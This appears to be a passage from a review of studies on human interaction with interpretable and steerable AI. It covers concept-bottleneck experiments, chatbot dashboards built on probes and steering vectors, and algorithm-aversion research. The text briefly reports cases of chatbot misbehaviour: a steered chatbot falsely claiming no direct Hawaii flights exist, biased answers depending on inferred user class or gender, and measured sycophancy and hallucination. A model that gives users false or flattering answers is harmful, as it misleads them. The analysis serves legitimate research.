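| Support | Correct answers, emails | Correct answers, birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and adjustable concepts | 83% | 83% |

With emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than alone, and the three did not differ significantly. With birds, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without support (p = 0.016 for fixed concepts and p = 0.005 for adjustable ones), and neither did significantly better than people who saw only the label. Adjustable concepts did not significantly improve on fixed ones in either experiment.

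The model alone would have scored 80% on these items, so even the best groups beat it by only about three points. The comparison also depends on how the researchers chose the items. The email model was 92.3% accurate on its full test set, a score that is much harder to improve on.

Seeing the concepts may have helped with birds partly because it taught people what to look for. Every participant saw three example photographs of each species, but only the groups with concepts also got a list of six features showing which species each one suggests. A printed list might have given people some of the same benefit without any model. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the list.

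### Did people catch the model's errors?

The sparrow results look less impressive when split by whether the model was right. When it was, people without support identified 74% of the birds, compared with 90% for people with fixed concepts and 89% for people with adjustable ones. Much of the improvement therefore came from following good advice. When the model was wrong, people with adjustable concepts were right 60% of the time, while the published averages imply that people without support were right about roughly 69% of those birds. The difference was not significant, but wrong advice probably misled some users even when they could see and change the concepts behind it.

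The results for emails are better evidence that a display can help people catch errors. When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts but couldn't change them answered correctly 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047). People who could change the concepts did no better than those who could only see them.

The clicks themselves show whether people noticed wrong concepts. Participants changed 22% of the email concepts that the model had got wrong and 9% of those it had got right. For birds the figures were 33% and 5%. (The captions to the paper's charts describe these as shares of trials, but the researchers analysed individual concepts.) Both differences were highly significant. Taking a wrong concept as the signal and a change as the response, these rates give the sensitivity index d′ and the criterion c:

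| Experiment | Changed when wrong | Changed when right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 22% | 9% | 0.57 | 1.06 |
| Birds | 33% | 5% | 1.20 | 1.04 |

The criterion is almost the same in both, so people were about equally reluctant to change a concept. But they were about twice as good at telling wrong concepts from right ones when looking at birds. That makes sense, since it's easier to see whether a chest is striped than to judge whether an email has an "operational tone". When two of the researchers labelled the concepts, they initially agreed on 90% of the bird labels but only 74% of the email labels. The index is only a rough guide, because it pools participants who clicked often with those who never clicked, and because the researchers had invited people to explore.

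When d′ is low, people can spoil more correct values than they fix. In the test set of 1,000 emails, the encoder got about 10% of the concept values wrong. At the rates above, participants looking at 100 such values would correct about 2 of the 10 wrong ones and spoil about 8 of the 90 right ones. In the bird test set, about 39% of the values were wrong, so participants looking at 100 values would correct about 13 of the 39 wrong ones and spoil about 3 of the 61 right ones. The items in the experiments were not a random sample of the test sets, so the true balance may have been different. Some of the "spoiled" email values may also have been reasonable disagreements, especially since language models produced the original labels.

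### Why corrections had more to offer with birds

On trials where people changed at least one concept, they correctly identified 88% of the birds, compared with 79% on other trials (p < 0.001). With emails, accuracy was about the same whether or not people changed a concept (82% and 83%). Bogani and colleagues suggest that concept bottleneck models help most when people find the task difficult and the concepts are easy to recognise. The results fit that explanation, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters.

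A simpler explanation is that correct concepts could improve the bird model much more than the email model. When the researchers replaced the encoder's concept values with the true ones, the bird predictor's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 100%, but the email predictor's rose only from 92.3% to 93%. Even a user who corrected every concept perfectly would barely have improved the email model's overall accuracy.

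The bird result was almost guaranteed. The dataset gives all birds of one species the same concept labels, and the researchers had picked six concepts on which the two species differ, so correcting all six in effect identifies the species. Before building such an interface, developers could easily compare the predictor's accuracy when given the true concepts with its accuracy when given the detected ones. If the two figures are close, there is little reason to ask users for corrections.

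Showing people an encoder's mistakes may also lead them to reject correct predictions. In an exploratory analysis of the bird experiment, people who could not change the concepts were less likely to follow a correct label when more of the concepts beside it were wrong. People who could change the concepts did not show this pattern, and the difference between the groups was just significant (p = 0.042). Being able to fix a visible mistake may stop people from rejecting a good prediction because of it. This needs a proper test, since each bird had at most two wrong concepts.

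### The people who never clicked

About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did so (31 of 87 in the email experiment and 30 of 86 in the bird experiment). When Bogani and colleagues excluded these people from the bird results, the average for the group with adjustable concepts rose from 83% to 86%, which was significantly better than the 79% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.049). This is the main evidence that interaction helps, but it depends on comparing people who chose to change concepts with everyone in the label-only group.

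People who click on boxes in an online experiment are probably more careful than those who don't, and careful people might identify more birds with any kind of support. Judging from the averages, the people who never clicked got about 77% right, slightly less than the label-only group. The label-only group must also have included people who would not have clicked, but the researchers could not identify and remove them.

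Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this problem but doubt that it fully explains the result, because leaving out the people who never clicked did not bring a comparable improvement with emails. Their regression tables weaken that argument. Leaving those people out raised the odds ratio for a correct answer with adjustable concepts, compared with no support, from 1.98 to 2.69 with birds, but also from 1.65 to 2.04 with emails, where changing a concept did not improve the answer. The rise with emails looks like the effect of keeping the more careful participants, which could also account for much of the rise with birds.

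However, among people who used the boxes in the bird experiment, answers were more accurate on the trials where they changed something. Differences in how careful people were can't explain this, but people may have clicked mostly when a feature was easy to see in the photograph, and those birds would be easier to identify anyway.

Researchers could settle the question by randomly requiring some participants to confirm or change every concept before answering, then comparing everyone in that group with everyone who had fixed concepts. The robot results suggest that asking only one well-chosen question per item might work better.

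The researchers also excluded 209 of the bird experiment's 551 recruits, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed, 130 were in the group without support. Those who remained in that group were probably unusually attentive, so the exclusions are more likely to have hidden a benefit of the model than to have created one. To even out the groups, the researchers stopped assigning people at random after the first 400, but they got the same results when they analysed only those 400.

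Adjustable concepts did not do significantly better than fixed ones (p = 0.71 with birds), even when the analysis left out people who never clicked. One likely reason is that participants made the final decision. Someone who noticed a striped chest that the model had missed could answer "Savannah" whether or not the concepts were adjustable. Correcting a concept matters more when the model's label is final unless someone changes its inputs, as with the Sudoku boards. Researchers have tested that arrangement mainly by simulating users who always make the corrections.

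## Can users read and steer a chatbot's internal state?

The sparrow model could show six concepts because its designers had chosen them in advance. A chatbot has no such list, and users would learn very little from reading its parameters, because no single parameter stands for formality or the user's age. The model behind TalkTuner has 13 billion parameters, which would take a person about 400 years to read at one per second.

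There are fewer activations, but still too many to show. At each layer (a stage of the computation), the TalkTuner model represents a piece of text as 5,120 numbers. Designers of image generators have faced the same problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *LatentGandr* that a slider for each internal dimension gives users full control in theory but becomes impractical with hundreds of dimensions, partly because the dimensions interact. But merging the dimensions into a few general sliders lets users reach combinations unlike anything the model has learned, where its output is less reliable.

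Designers of chatbot interfaces therefore look for *directions*, combinations of activations that rise and fall with something people can name. Huang and colleagues use the term "Neural Representation Interaction" for using a model's internals as an interface. They sort such interfaces by what users can do (inspect, steer or edit), which part of the model they give access to, what that part is supposed to represent, and what the interface is for. Of the eleven existing interfaces in their survey, eight work on activations and none on parameters.

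### Finding a direction and moving along it

In a simplified example, a model's internal state is only two numbers, currently x = (2, 1). Researchers want to know whether its next answer will be formal.

One method is to collect formal and casual answers from the model, record the activations and subtract one average from the other. The result is a *contrast vector*:

v = average activation for formal answers − average activation for casual answers

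If the averages are (1.5, 2) and (−1.5, −2), then v = (3, 4). To find out how far the current state lies in this direction, researchers compute

score = x·v / ‖v‖

The numerator multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, giving 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. The denominator is the length of v, 5, so the score is 10 / 5 = 2. The average formal answer scores 2.5 and the average casual answer scores −2.5, so the next answer will probably be formal.

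A *linear probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples. It uses the same kind of formula as the loan model, with activations in place of income and missed payments:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

If training sets the weights θ to (0.3, 0.4), then θ·x is 1, and the probe gives a 73% chance that the answer will be formal.

Both methods need a trait to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* instead produces a long list of candidate features, which somebody has to name afterwards. It is a second neural network that rebuilds the activations from a few active features at a time:

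h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Here h is the list of feature values, x̂ is the rebuilt activation, and the W and b terms are learned numbers. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training penalises the difference between x and x̂, and also the total size of the feature values, which keeps most of them at zero. If a feature is active mainly in texts about cake, researchers label it "cake". Each feature has its own direction, which is a column of W_D.

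All three methods produce a direction, and steering means adding some of it to the activations while the model runs:

x′ = x + N × v̂

The vector v̂ is the direction scaled to a length of 1, here (0.6, 0.8), and N is the strength. Suppose the first of the model's two numbers also tracks how long the answer will be.

| Strength N | New state | Formality score | Probe's estimate for "formal" | Length score |
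|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 2 | 73% | 2 |
| −3 | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 | 38% | 0.2 |
| +5 | (5, 5) | 7 | 97% | 5 |

Moving the slider to −3 makes the answer less formal but also much shorter, because the directions for formality and length overlap. Moving it to +5 gives a score of 7, far above the average formal answer's 2.5. The model rarely reaches such a state by itself, so its text may become incoherent.

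### A dashboard of what the model has inferred about the user

Earlier papers had suggested showing chatbot users a dashboard of the model's internal states but had not tested one on people. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a working prototype, TalkTuner, on the open model LLaMa2Chat-13B. TalkTuner displays the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and social class.

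To train the probes, the researchers needed conversations with users whose attributes were known. They couldn't find suitable ones, so they generated 13,900 by having language models play users with assigned attributes. They trained a separate probe for each category, such as "adolescent" or "older adult". To take a reading, the system adds an unfinished sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and applies the probes to the activations at the end of that sentence. On synthetic conversations not used in training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

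The dashboard shows the most likely category for each attribute and a confidence percentage. Users can pin a category at 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then regenerates its answer. To apply the pin, the system adds a vector of strength 8 to the activations in ten of the model's layers until the answer is complete. The intervention is tightly bounded because users can change only four attributes and cannot choose the strength.

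Chen and colleagues tested the pins with 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style your hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question under opposite settings and asked GPT-4 which answer went with which setting. It matched them correctly for 100% of questions on age, 93% on gender, 100% on education and 97% on class. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

The pins clearly change the chatbot's answers, but the researchers picked questions whose answers were likely to depend on the attribute, and they did not check what else changed. One example suggests that a lot else could. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights. With the user's class set to low, it said that no direct flights were available. A user who only wanted cheaper suggestions would have got false information.

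### What 19 people did with the dashboard

Nineteen people then used TalkTuner to get advice on an outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. Most were students or researchers with a background in science or technology. They did one task with a plain chatbot, one with the dashboard visible and one with the dashboard and its controls.

After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about participants' age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Accuracy over all turns was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. (The researchers had not asked about social class, so they could not check it.)

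These figures measure how often the dashboard is right about the user, not how accurately it shows the model's estimate of the user. One man complained that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, and the dashboard showed that it had classified him as female. The dashboard was wrong about his gender but apparently right about the model's estimate, which is what a user needs to know to explain a strange answer. The lower accuracy for women could therefore mean that the model misjudges women more often or that the probes read its estimates less accurately, and these figures can't distinguish the two.

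Nearly half the participants identified biased responses, many of them by using the controls to change their profile and then comparing the answers. One participant asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary, and the chatbot shortened it to eight days when he set his class to low. Three participants got longer or more detailed answers when they set their gender to male.

These discoveries are the study's best evidence that access to internal states can help people catch faults. But chatbots often give a different answer when asked the same question twice, so one shorter reply may be a coincidence. To rule this out, users would have to generate several answers at each setting, which an interface could easily do for them. The study also had no planted faults, so nobody knows how many biases participants missed.

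Participants wanted to see the model's estimates (6.1 out of 7) and to use the controls (6.0), and they were significantly more willing to use the full dashboard than the plain chatbot. The researchers gave them questionnaires only after those two versions, not after the view-only one, so the ratings can't separate the effect of seeing the estimates from that of changing them. Participants may also feel more in control without having more control.

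Five people also said it was uncomfortable to see the chatbot's inferences about them, and seven worried about privacy. One pointed out that a poor person might not enjoy having to tell the system that they are poor. Others said they would rather see and adjust the estimates than have the chatbot use them out of sight.

### Predicting how a chatbot will behave

A chatbot's internal state also contains information about how the chatbot itself is likely to behave. This information would help the many people who now write their own instructions for a chatbot companion and find out only in conversation that it flatters them or makes things up. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) uses contrast vectors to turn such instructions into a chart of expected traits. The chart covers eight pairs of opposites, including empathetic versus unempathetic and sycophantic (telling users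 what they want to hear) versus honest.

Eighty people wrote instructions for an emotional support chatbot and predicted its traits. Only 42 of them then saw the chart. Everyone had ten minutes to talk to the chatbot and could revise their instructions.

Toxicity never appeared in the scores. Participants misjudged 11 of the other 15 traits, mostly in the chatbot's favor. They expected more empathy, encouragement and honesty than the scores indicated, and less sycophancy. But their predictions correlated with the scores for all 15 traits, so they had a fair idea of which instructions would produce more of a trait and were wrong mainly about how much.

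Participants were judged against the probe's scores, not the chatbot's observed behaviour, so whether they were wrong depends on how accurate the scores were. To check the scores, Karny and colleagues had a language model write instructions that called for each trait at five levels. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for empathy, sociality, formality, humour and toxicity, but only 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement. For hallucination (made-up statements) it explained 34%, so a participant who disagreed with the chart about that trait could well have been right.

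Some of the apparent optimism may also come from a difference in scales. The researchers set the end points of their scale using the most extreme scores that their own test instructions produced, so a score of 60% means 60% of that maximum. Someone who predicts "6 out of 10" for empathy probably doesn't have that maximum in mind.

People who saw the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7 afterwards, compared with 5.13 for the others (p = 0.042). This is weak evidence that the chart raised trust, because it was the only significant result among ten comparisons of questionnaire answers, and the change in trust from the start to the end of the study did not differ significantly between the groups.

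The chart had no detectable effect on what people did. Those who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their instructions, compared with 1.58 for the others, and the two groups' finished chatbots had similar traits. Participants still found the chart helpful (5.98 out of 7). If it increased their trust, that is a little worrying, because they became no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. They did not predict the traits again after seeing the chart, so the study could not show whether they had learned anything from it.

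*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes a study in which 246 people predicted a chatbot's behaviour from its instructions, then assessed its behaviour after a timed conversation. Some saw no chart, some saw a fixed one, and some saw one that changed at every turn. The system reads the activations at the end of the user's message, so it can update the chart before the reply appears.

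Both charts improved people's judgements by about a third of a standard deviation and reduced overconfidence. The changing chart did better than the fixed one by a similar amount. The gains were modest, but they were in what people could anticipate and recognise, not just in what they thought of the display.

The readings were also better this time. The team used a larger model and only six traits, and the requested level of each trait explained at least 90% of the variation in its score. But the instructions in this check explicitly asked for a certain level of a trait, and a gradual change over a long conversation may be harder to read. The new chart is view-only, like the earlier one, so a user who sees sycophancy rising can reword a message or stop but can't lower the sycophancy directly.

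### Sliders that come from the model's own drafts

TalkTuner's designers chose its four attributes, whereas *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) derives its controls from the model. The user can turn them up or down while revising a text. For each writing task, the system generates 30 drafts, records their activations and finds up to three directions along which the drafts differ most. A second language model compares drafts from the two ends of each direction and names the direction. For a message about a sudden production crash, the sliders were "urgency", "formality" and "directness".

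Moving the sliders changes the activations at one layer as each new piece of text appears:

new activation = old activation + length of old activation × (sum of each slider's value × its direction)

Each slider runs from −1.5 to 1.5. This is a loose limit, since a single slider at either end adds a vector 1.5 times as long as the activation.

Sixteen people revised five texts with these sliders and the same five by typing requests to a chatbot. They couldn't type requests in the slider condition, although the full system allows both. The median effort rating fell from 6 out of 7 with typing to 2 with sliders, and the average time per text fell from 5.7 to 3.2 minutes. People felt equally successful with both. Fifteen of the 16 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt, though all of them said they wanted the changes. One participant who was struggling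 to describe a storm found a slider called "dissonance" and said, "I couldn't think of how to describe it".

Despite the difference in effort, people were divided over which method made them feel more in control, with nine choosing the sliders and seven choosing typing. They split eight to eight on which they would use for their own writing. Those who preferred typing valued the freedom to say exactly what they wanted.

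Participants also noticed side effects like the shorter answer in the two-number example. They gave a median rating of 4.5 out of 7 when asked whether the sliders changed only what their labels described, which was not significantly above the midpoint. Thirteen of the 16 used a view that marked every change in the text. This view is probably the most useful part of the interface because the sliders are imperfect, and it lets people check the result without trusting the label.

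The study can't show that the saved effort came from steering activations, because sliders that added phrases such as "more formal" to the prompt might have worked just as well. Nobody independently rated the finished texts, so those written faster may have been somewhat worse.

Mallavarapu and Gu compared the slider names they discovered with names that a commercial chatbot proposed for the same tasks. Eight other people judged 81% of the discovered names useful and 84% of the proposed ones. They judged 29% of the discovered names both useful and unexpected, against 17% of the proposed ones. This is some reason to look inside the model for ideas, but these people saw only the names and didn't try the sliders.

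### Are readable features also good controls?

The direction in a model's internal state that best reveals a trait may not be a good one for changing it. The direction may rise and fall with the trait without doing much to cause it, just as a thermometer shows how warm a room is, but holding a match to it won't heat the room. An interface that puts a label next to a slider wrongly implies that a direction good for reading a trait must also be good for changing it.

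Chen and colleagues trained two sets of probes for TalkTuner, each at a different point in the conversation. One set was slightly more accurate at reading the user's attributes, but steering with it succeeded on only 80% to 93% of the questions, compared with 93% to 100% for the other. TalkTuner therefore uses the more accurate set for the display and the other for the steering buttons.

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and scored each separately for readability and steering.

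The readability score works like a simulatability test with a language model in place of the person. The language model writes a description of a feature from examples, then predicts which new texts will activate it, and the score is the share of correct predictions. For the steering score, a language model rates the steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the intended concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. The three ratings are then combined:

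steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

This formula, the harmonic mean, gives a text 0 overall if it scores 0 on any one count. A text that scores 2 for the concept, 2 for fluency and 0 for following the instruction therefore gets 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. This is sensible, because a chatbot that writes fluently about the chosen concept but ignores the user's request is not under useful control.

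To compare the two scores, Wang and colleagues took every possible pair of autoencoders and checked whether the more readable one also steered better. They summarised the result with Kendall's τ, which ignores ties in its simplest form:

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

The value was about 0.30, meaning that the more readable autoencoder was also better for steering in roughly 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest (0.54) among the autoencoders with the fewest active features and disappeared among those with the most.

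Many features hardly affect a model's output, so the researchers then selected features that do. They amplified one feature at a time and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next words. Choosing features by this test improved steering by 52.5% on average over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected features, the link between how readable a feature was and how well it steered the model fell to about zero.

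The scores are for whole autoencoders, so they don't show that any particular readable feature steers badly. A designer could still test features one by one and keep only those that people can understand and that work as controls. But given these results, a clear label is not evidence that the slider beside it will work. The results are also consistent with TalkTuner's use of separate directions for reading and steering. The drawback of using separate directions is that the number the user sees doesn't measure exactly what the user changes.

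### Steering or simply asking

A chatbot user can always ask for a different answer instead of steering the model's internal state. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared several steering methods with plain instructions on three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters.

In one test, the models had to answer questions in a certain form, such as in lower case, in a single sentence or without commas. They complied 90% to 96% of the time when given the instruction in words, but only 28% to 39% of the time when steered without it, using the best steering method for each model. Every steering method failed every time when the answer had to end with a particular sentence.

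This is a hard test for steering, which suits matters of degree better than exact wording, and users don't need a slider to avoid commas. The side effects of successful steering are more worrying. Cai and colleagues tried to make the models reason more briefly about mathematical problems. On the Llama model, steering with a direction taken from a linear probe shortened the reasoning by 23%, but the share of correct answers fell from 51% to 34%. Telling the same model to be brief shortened the reasoning by 30%, and 47% of its answers were correct. Someone who moved a "shorter" slider would see the shorter text at once but might not notice that more of the answers were wrong.

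The best steering method did beat instructions on all three models in tasks that required using software tools over several turns, but by less than three percentage points and with success rates no higher than 10.5%. Steering also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points on mathematics problems similar to those used to find the direction, but these gains did not carry over reliably to other sets of problems.

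Steering may still be useful for lasting preferences that people find tedious or difficult to spell out. *Steerable Chatbots* gives the example of a woman on a low income who tells a chatbot that she wants to treat herself. The chatbot suggests a Michelin-starred restaurant. If she had a lasting setting for budget options, the chatbot could answer the same request with a restaurant at the upper end of what she can afford. The paper argues that the setting would act as a soft constraint, and her words would still decide what she gets within it.

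The three versions tested with 14 people differ in who controls this setting. The version that learns it from the conversation takes the least effort, but it changes the model's behaviour without showing the user what has changed. All three adjust only one preference at a time, because too much steering makes a model unstable.

### How memories and style settings differ

Commercial assistants generally personalise their answers through text. According to *Steerable Chatbots*, they use a stored memory of preferences the user mentioned in earlier conversations, or rely on the user to write good instructions. Some let people read and delete these memories, or choose a tone from a menu.

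In the terms used for the loan model, these are mostly interventions at the input. A stored note such as "the user is a vegetarian" is added to the text that the model processes, much as if the user had typed it again. The advantages are that anyone can read the note, no probe is involved that might misread it, and correcting it doesn't push the model into an unusual state.

But a list of memories shows what the assistant has stored, not what the model has inferred. TalkTuner's estimates of age, gender and education came from the current conversation alone. A user could delete every memory, ask a few questions about school holidays, and still get answers written for a parent, with nothing on the memory page to explain why.

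Huang and colleagues imagine an application, "Latent Mirror", that would close this gap. In their example, a user wonders why an assistant keeps recommending low-sodium recipes and short walks. The application shows that the assistant inferred a chronic illness from a symptom the user mentioned once. The user can then suppress the inference and compare the answers with and without it. Nobody has built the application, and it would need much more reliable readings than Neural Transparency's readings for hallucination. Huang and colleagues also warn that such detailed profiles could help companies target advertising.

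Outside developers can't add a display like this to most commercial chatbots, because steering and probing require access to the activations. The prototypes described here therefore run on open models of at most 13 billion parameters, and their results may not carry over to the much larger models that most people use. The companies that own those larger models have the necessary access, and Huang and colleagues report that researchers have already trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. A company could therefore offer a dashboard like TalkTuner's, but users couldn't check its readings against the activations.

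## How much power to intervene should users have?

Designers of adjustable controls have to decide how much users may change. TalkTuner, for example, uses a fixed steering strength. Users with too much control can spoil good results or harm people who never see the interface, while users with too little may feel better about a model they still can't correct.

### Six ways to limit an intervention

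A *bounded intervention* has a limit on what users may change, by how much, how often or for whom. Designers can choose from six main kinds of limit.

| Limit on | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A loan officer may move a credit score by at most 0.10 | She moves every score in the same direction |
| Number | A forecaster may replace 10 of a model's 20 forecasts | He makes ten very large mistakes |
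| Scope | A nurse may correct a patient's recorded age, but not how the model weighs age | She enters a false age |
| Duration | A shop manager's order for extra umbrellas ends with the festival weekend | The weekend is dry |
| Reversibility | An email user can undo any edit to the sorting program | She has already missed an urgent message |
| Approval | A hospital uses an edited risk model only after a second physician signs it off | The second physician signs without reading |

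Limits often work better together. The cap on credit scores doesn't stop an officer from adding 0.10 for every applicant from her home town. A monthly limit on the number of changes would stop her, but it might also keep her from correcting a batch of errors.

Undoing an edit doesn't always reverse its effects. A bank can restore an old weight in seconds, but it can't easily call back the loans it made in the meantime. For edits like this, a delay before the change takes effect may be more useful than an undo button.

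*Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reproduces an older scale of automation that distinguishes two kinds of approval. At one level the computer acts only if a person approves, and at the next it acts unless the person stops it in time. The bank could apply either rule when one officer wants to edit a weight and a colleague has to check the edit. If the colleague is too busy to respond, the first rule blocks even a good edit, and the second lets even a bad one through. The first rule seems right for a weight that affects thousands of applicants, while the second may be enough for an edit to a single applicant's file.

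### Forecasts that people could adjust by two points

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested how much freedom people need before they will use an imperfect model. *Algorithm aversion* is reluctance to rely on an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even if its forecasts are better than one's own.

In the main task, participants read nine facts about an American high school student and predicted the student's percentile on a national maths test. A statistical model made the same prediction from the same facts. The researchers told everyone that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentile points on average, and they paid larger bonuses for more accurate forecasts.

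Before making 20 forecasts, participants chose between the model and their own judgement. If they chose the model, their group determined how far they could change its forecasts. Those who chose their own judgement never saw the model's forecasts. An earlier version of the paper by Dietvorst and colleagues also reports a second task, in which people ranked American states from 1 to 50 by number of airline passengers.

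| Task | Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, in a laboratory | None | 32% |
| | Up to 10 points each | 76% |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Test scores, online | None | 47% |
| | Up to 10 points each | 71% |
| | Up to 5 points each | 71% |
| | Up to 2 points each | 68% |
| Airline passengers, online | None | 47% |
| | Up to 5 ranks each | 75% |
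| | Any change to 10 of the 20 | 77% |

People were much more willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts, and how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. They also adjusted the forecasts less than they were allowed to. In the online test-score experiment, people with a 10-point limit moved the forecasts by 5.0 points on average, and those with a 2-point limit moved them by 1.3.

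In both test-score experiments, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors than people who couldn't. The reason was mainly that more of them used it. A third experiment, with 818 people, gives an idea of the size of this effect. In its second round, people who chose to rely on their own forecasts were off by 24.5 points on average, those who used the model unchanged by 18.2, and those who adjusted it by up to 10 points by 17.9. If s is the share of people using the model, then

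average error = s × error with the model + (1 − s) × error without it

With 47% of people using an unchangeable model, this gives 21.5 points. With 70% using an adjustable one, it gives 19.9. Almost all of the improvement comes from people giving up their own forecasts, and very little from the adjustments. (The calculation is rough, because it combines two experiments and people chose their own method.)

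The first round of that experiment gives a cleaner comparison because the researchers assigned the methods at random. People who had to accept the model's forecasts made significantly smaller errors than people who could change them freely (p = 0.021). The errors of people with a 10-point limit fell in between and did not differ significantly from either group's. An organisation that cared only about accuracy on this task and could force its staff to comply would therefore allow no adjustments.

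But people who had to accept the model's forecasts were less satisfied, and only 12% of them chose to use the model unchanged in the second round, compared with 30% of those who had been able to adjust it. Part of that difference may have arisen because people in the compulsory group had made no forecasts of their own and so had not seen how large their own errors would be.

In the airline task, the kind of limit mattered even though people found both kinds equally attractive. People who could make any change to ten forecasts moved those ten by 4.2 ranks on average, while those with a 5-rank limit moved theirs by 1.8. The first group used the model more often than people who couldn't adjust it at all, but their errors were about as large.

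### Later attempts to repeat the result

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a new task in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, and also varied whether people could see how the model worked. Their 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. The model was a GAM, which has one curve per feature, and half the participants saw its curves.

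When people could not change the forecasts, 51% chose the model, compared with 74% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bicycles (p = 0.003). This is close to the original result. Seeing the curves made little difference: 64% of people who saw them chose the model, compared with 60% of those who did not (p = 0.724). The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect of transparency, and people saw the curves only once, before they made their choice. Still, it would probably have detected an effect as large as that of allowing adjustments.

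Average errors were 128 bicycles for the group that could not adjust the forecasts, 110 for the group that could adjust them within the limit, and 100 for the group that could change them freely. The model's own average error was about 80, lower than any group's. But 68 people beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its forecasts. Some were probably lucky over 20 forecasts, and others may have noticed real weaknesses in the model.

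In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, predicted the same American test scores, but they chose between a model's recommendations and equally accurate ones from another person. When they had to accept the recommendations unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the recommendations raised this by 7 percentage points, a much smaller effect than in the other studies. One likely reason is that nobody could reject advice altogether, so people who preferred their own judgement had no way to show it.

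The adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Participants were less likely to change recommendations with large errors, and tended to change them less when they did. They had no information that the model lacked, so a badly wrong forecast probably looked as plausible to them as a good one. They still reported more confidence in their predictions than people who couldn't make adjustments (48 out of 100, compared with 41).

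### Why acceptance doesn't show understanding

In the online test-score experiment, people who could change the model's predictions by up to 2 points chose the model 21 percentage points more often than people who couldn't change them. Neither group had seen how the model worked, so a better understanding of it doesn't explain the difference.

The appeal of adjusting forecasts may have little to do with algorithms. People seem to want a say in any result they expect to be imperfect. In another experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants a model's forecasts and others another person's. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 points raised the share who chose the person's from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose the model's from 46% to 69%.

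Acceptance can even fall when a model is easier to understand. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes an experiment at Tapestry, a New York fashion group, where employees decide how many items to send to each shop. They received recommendations from either a model they could interpret or one they couldn't, and they were less averse to the one they couldn't interpret. Perhaps people who can follow a model's reasons find more to object to. That could be good if the objections are sound, but it would look like a failure in a study that measured only acceptance.

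A company could exploit people's willingness to accept a model in exchange for very little control. The model in the test-score task was off by 17.5 points on average, so a 2-point adjustment could correct only a small part of a typical error. That was still enough to persuade many people to use the model who would otherwise have refused it, and some might be as content with a control that did nothing.

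### A say in how the model is built

Besides adjusting a forecast (*outcome control*), people could have a say in how developers build the model (*process control*). *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compares the two. Letting people choose the training algorithm (the method by which a model learns from data) reduced aversion, but letting them change which inputs the model used did not. People with both kinds of control were no more willing to use the model than people with only one.

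This pattern is surprising because deciding whether a loan model may use an applicant's postcode seems far more meaningful than choosing between two training methods that most people can't tell apart. If people accepted models because they had shaped them in ways they understood, choosing the inputs should have worked better. People who removed an input may have worried that they had weakened the model.

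The result needs to be replicated before anyone bases a design on it. Cheng and Chouldechova recruited participants on two crowdsourcing sites. Their full paper, also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, reports that they only partly confirmed the earlier findings on outcome control and had difficulties with reproducibility.

Process control may have another advantage for professional forecasters. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews earlier research and reports that letting people choose a model and its parameters can make them more satisfied and less inclined to adjust the forecasts afterwards. They don't always pick the best model, but they are often good at avoiding the worst. This suggests that experienced staff could rule out bad models at the start and then make fewer changes to individual forecasts.

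### Managers who override a company's model

Unlike students in an experiment, who see only the facts that the researchers give them, a manager may know that a competitor is closing down or that roadworks will keep customers away. Many companies therefore let people overrule their models. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe how algorithms at the online retailer Zalando price the vast majority of products, while managers monitor the prices and can override them.

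In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha tested the effect of letting merchants at a car parts retailer override its automated tool for stocking decisions. The overrides significantly reduced profits. The merchants were professionals working with products they knew, so experience in the job is not enough to make overrides worthwhile.

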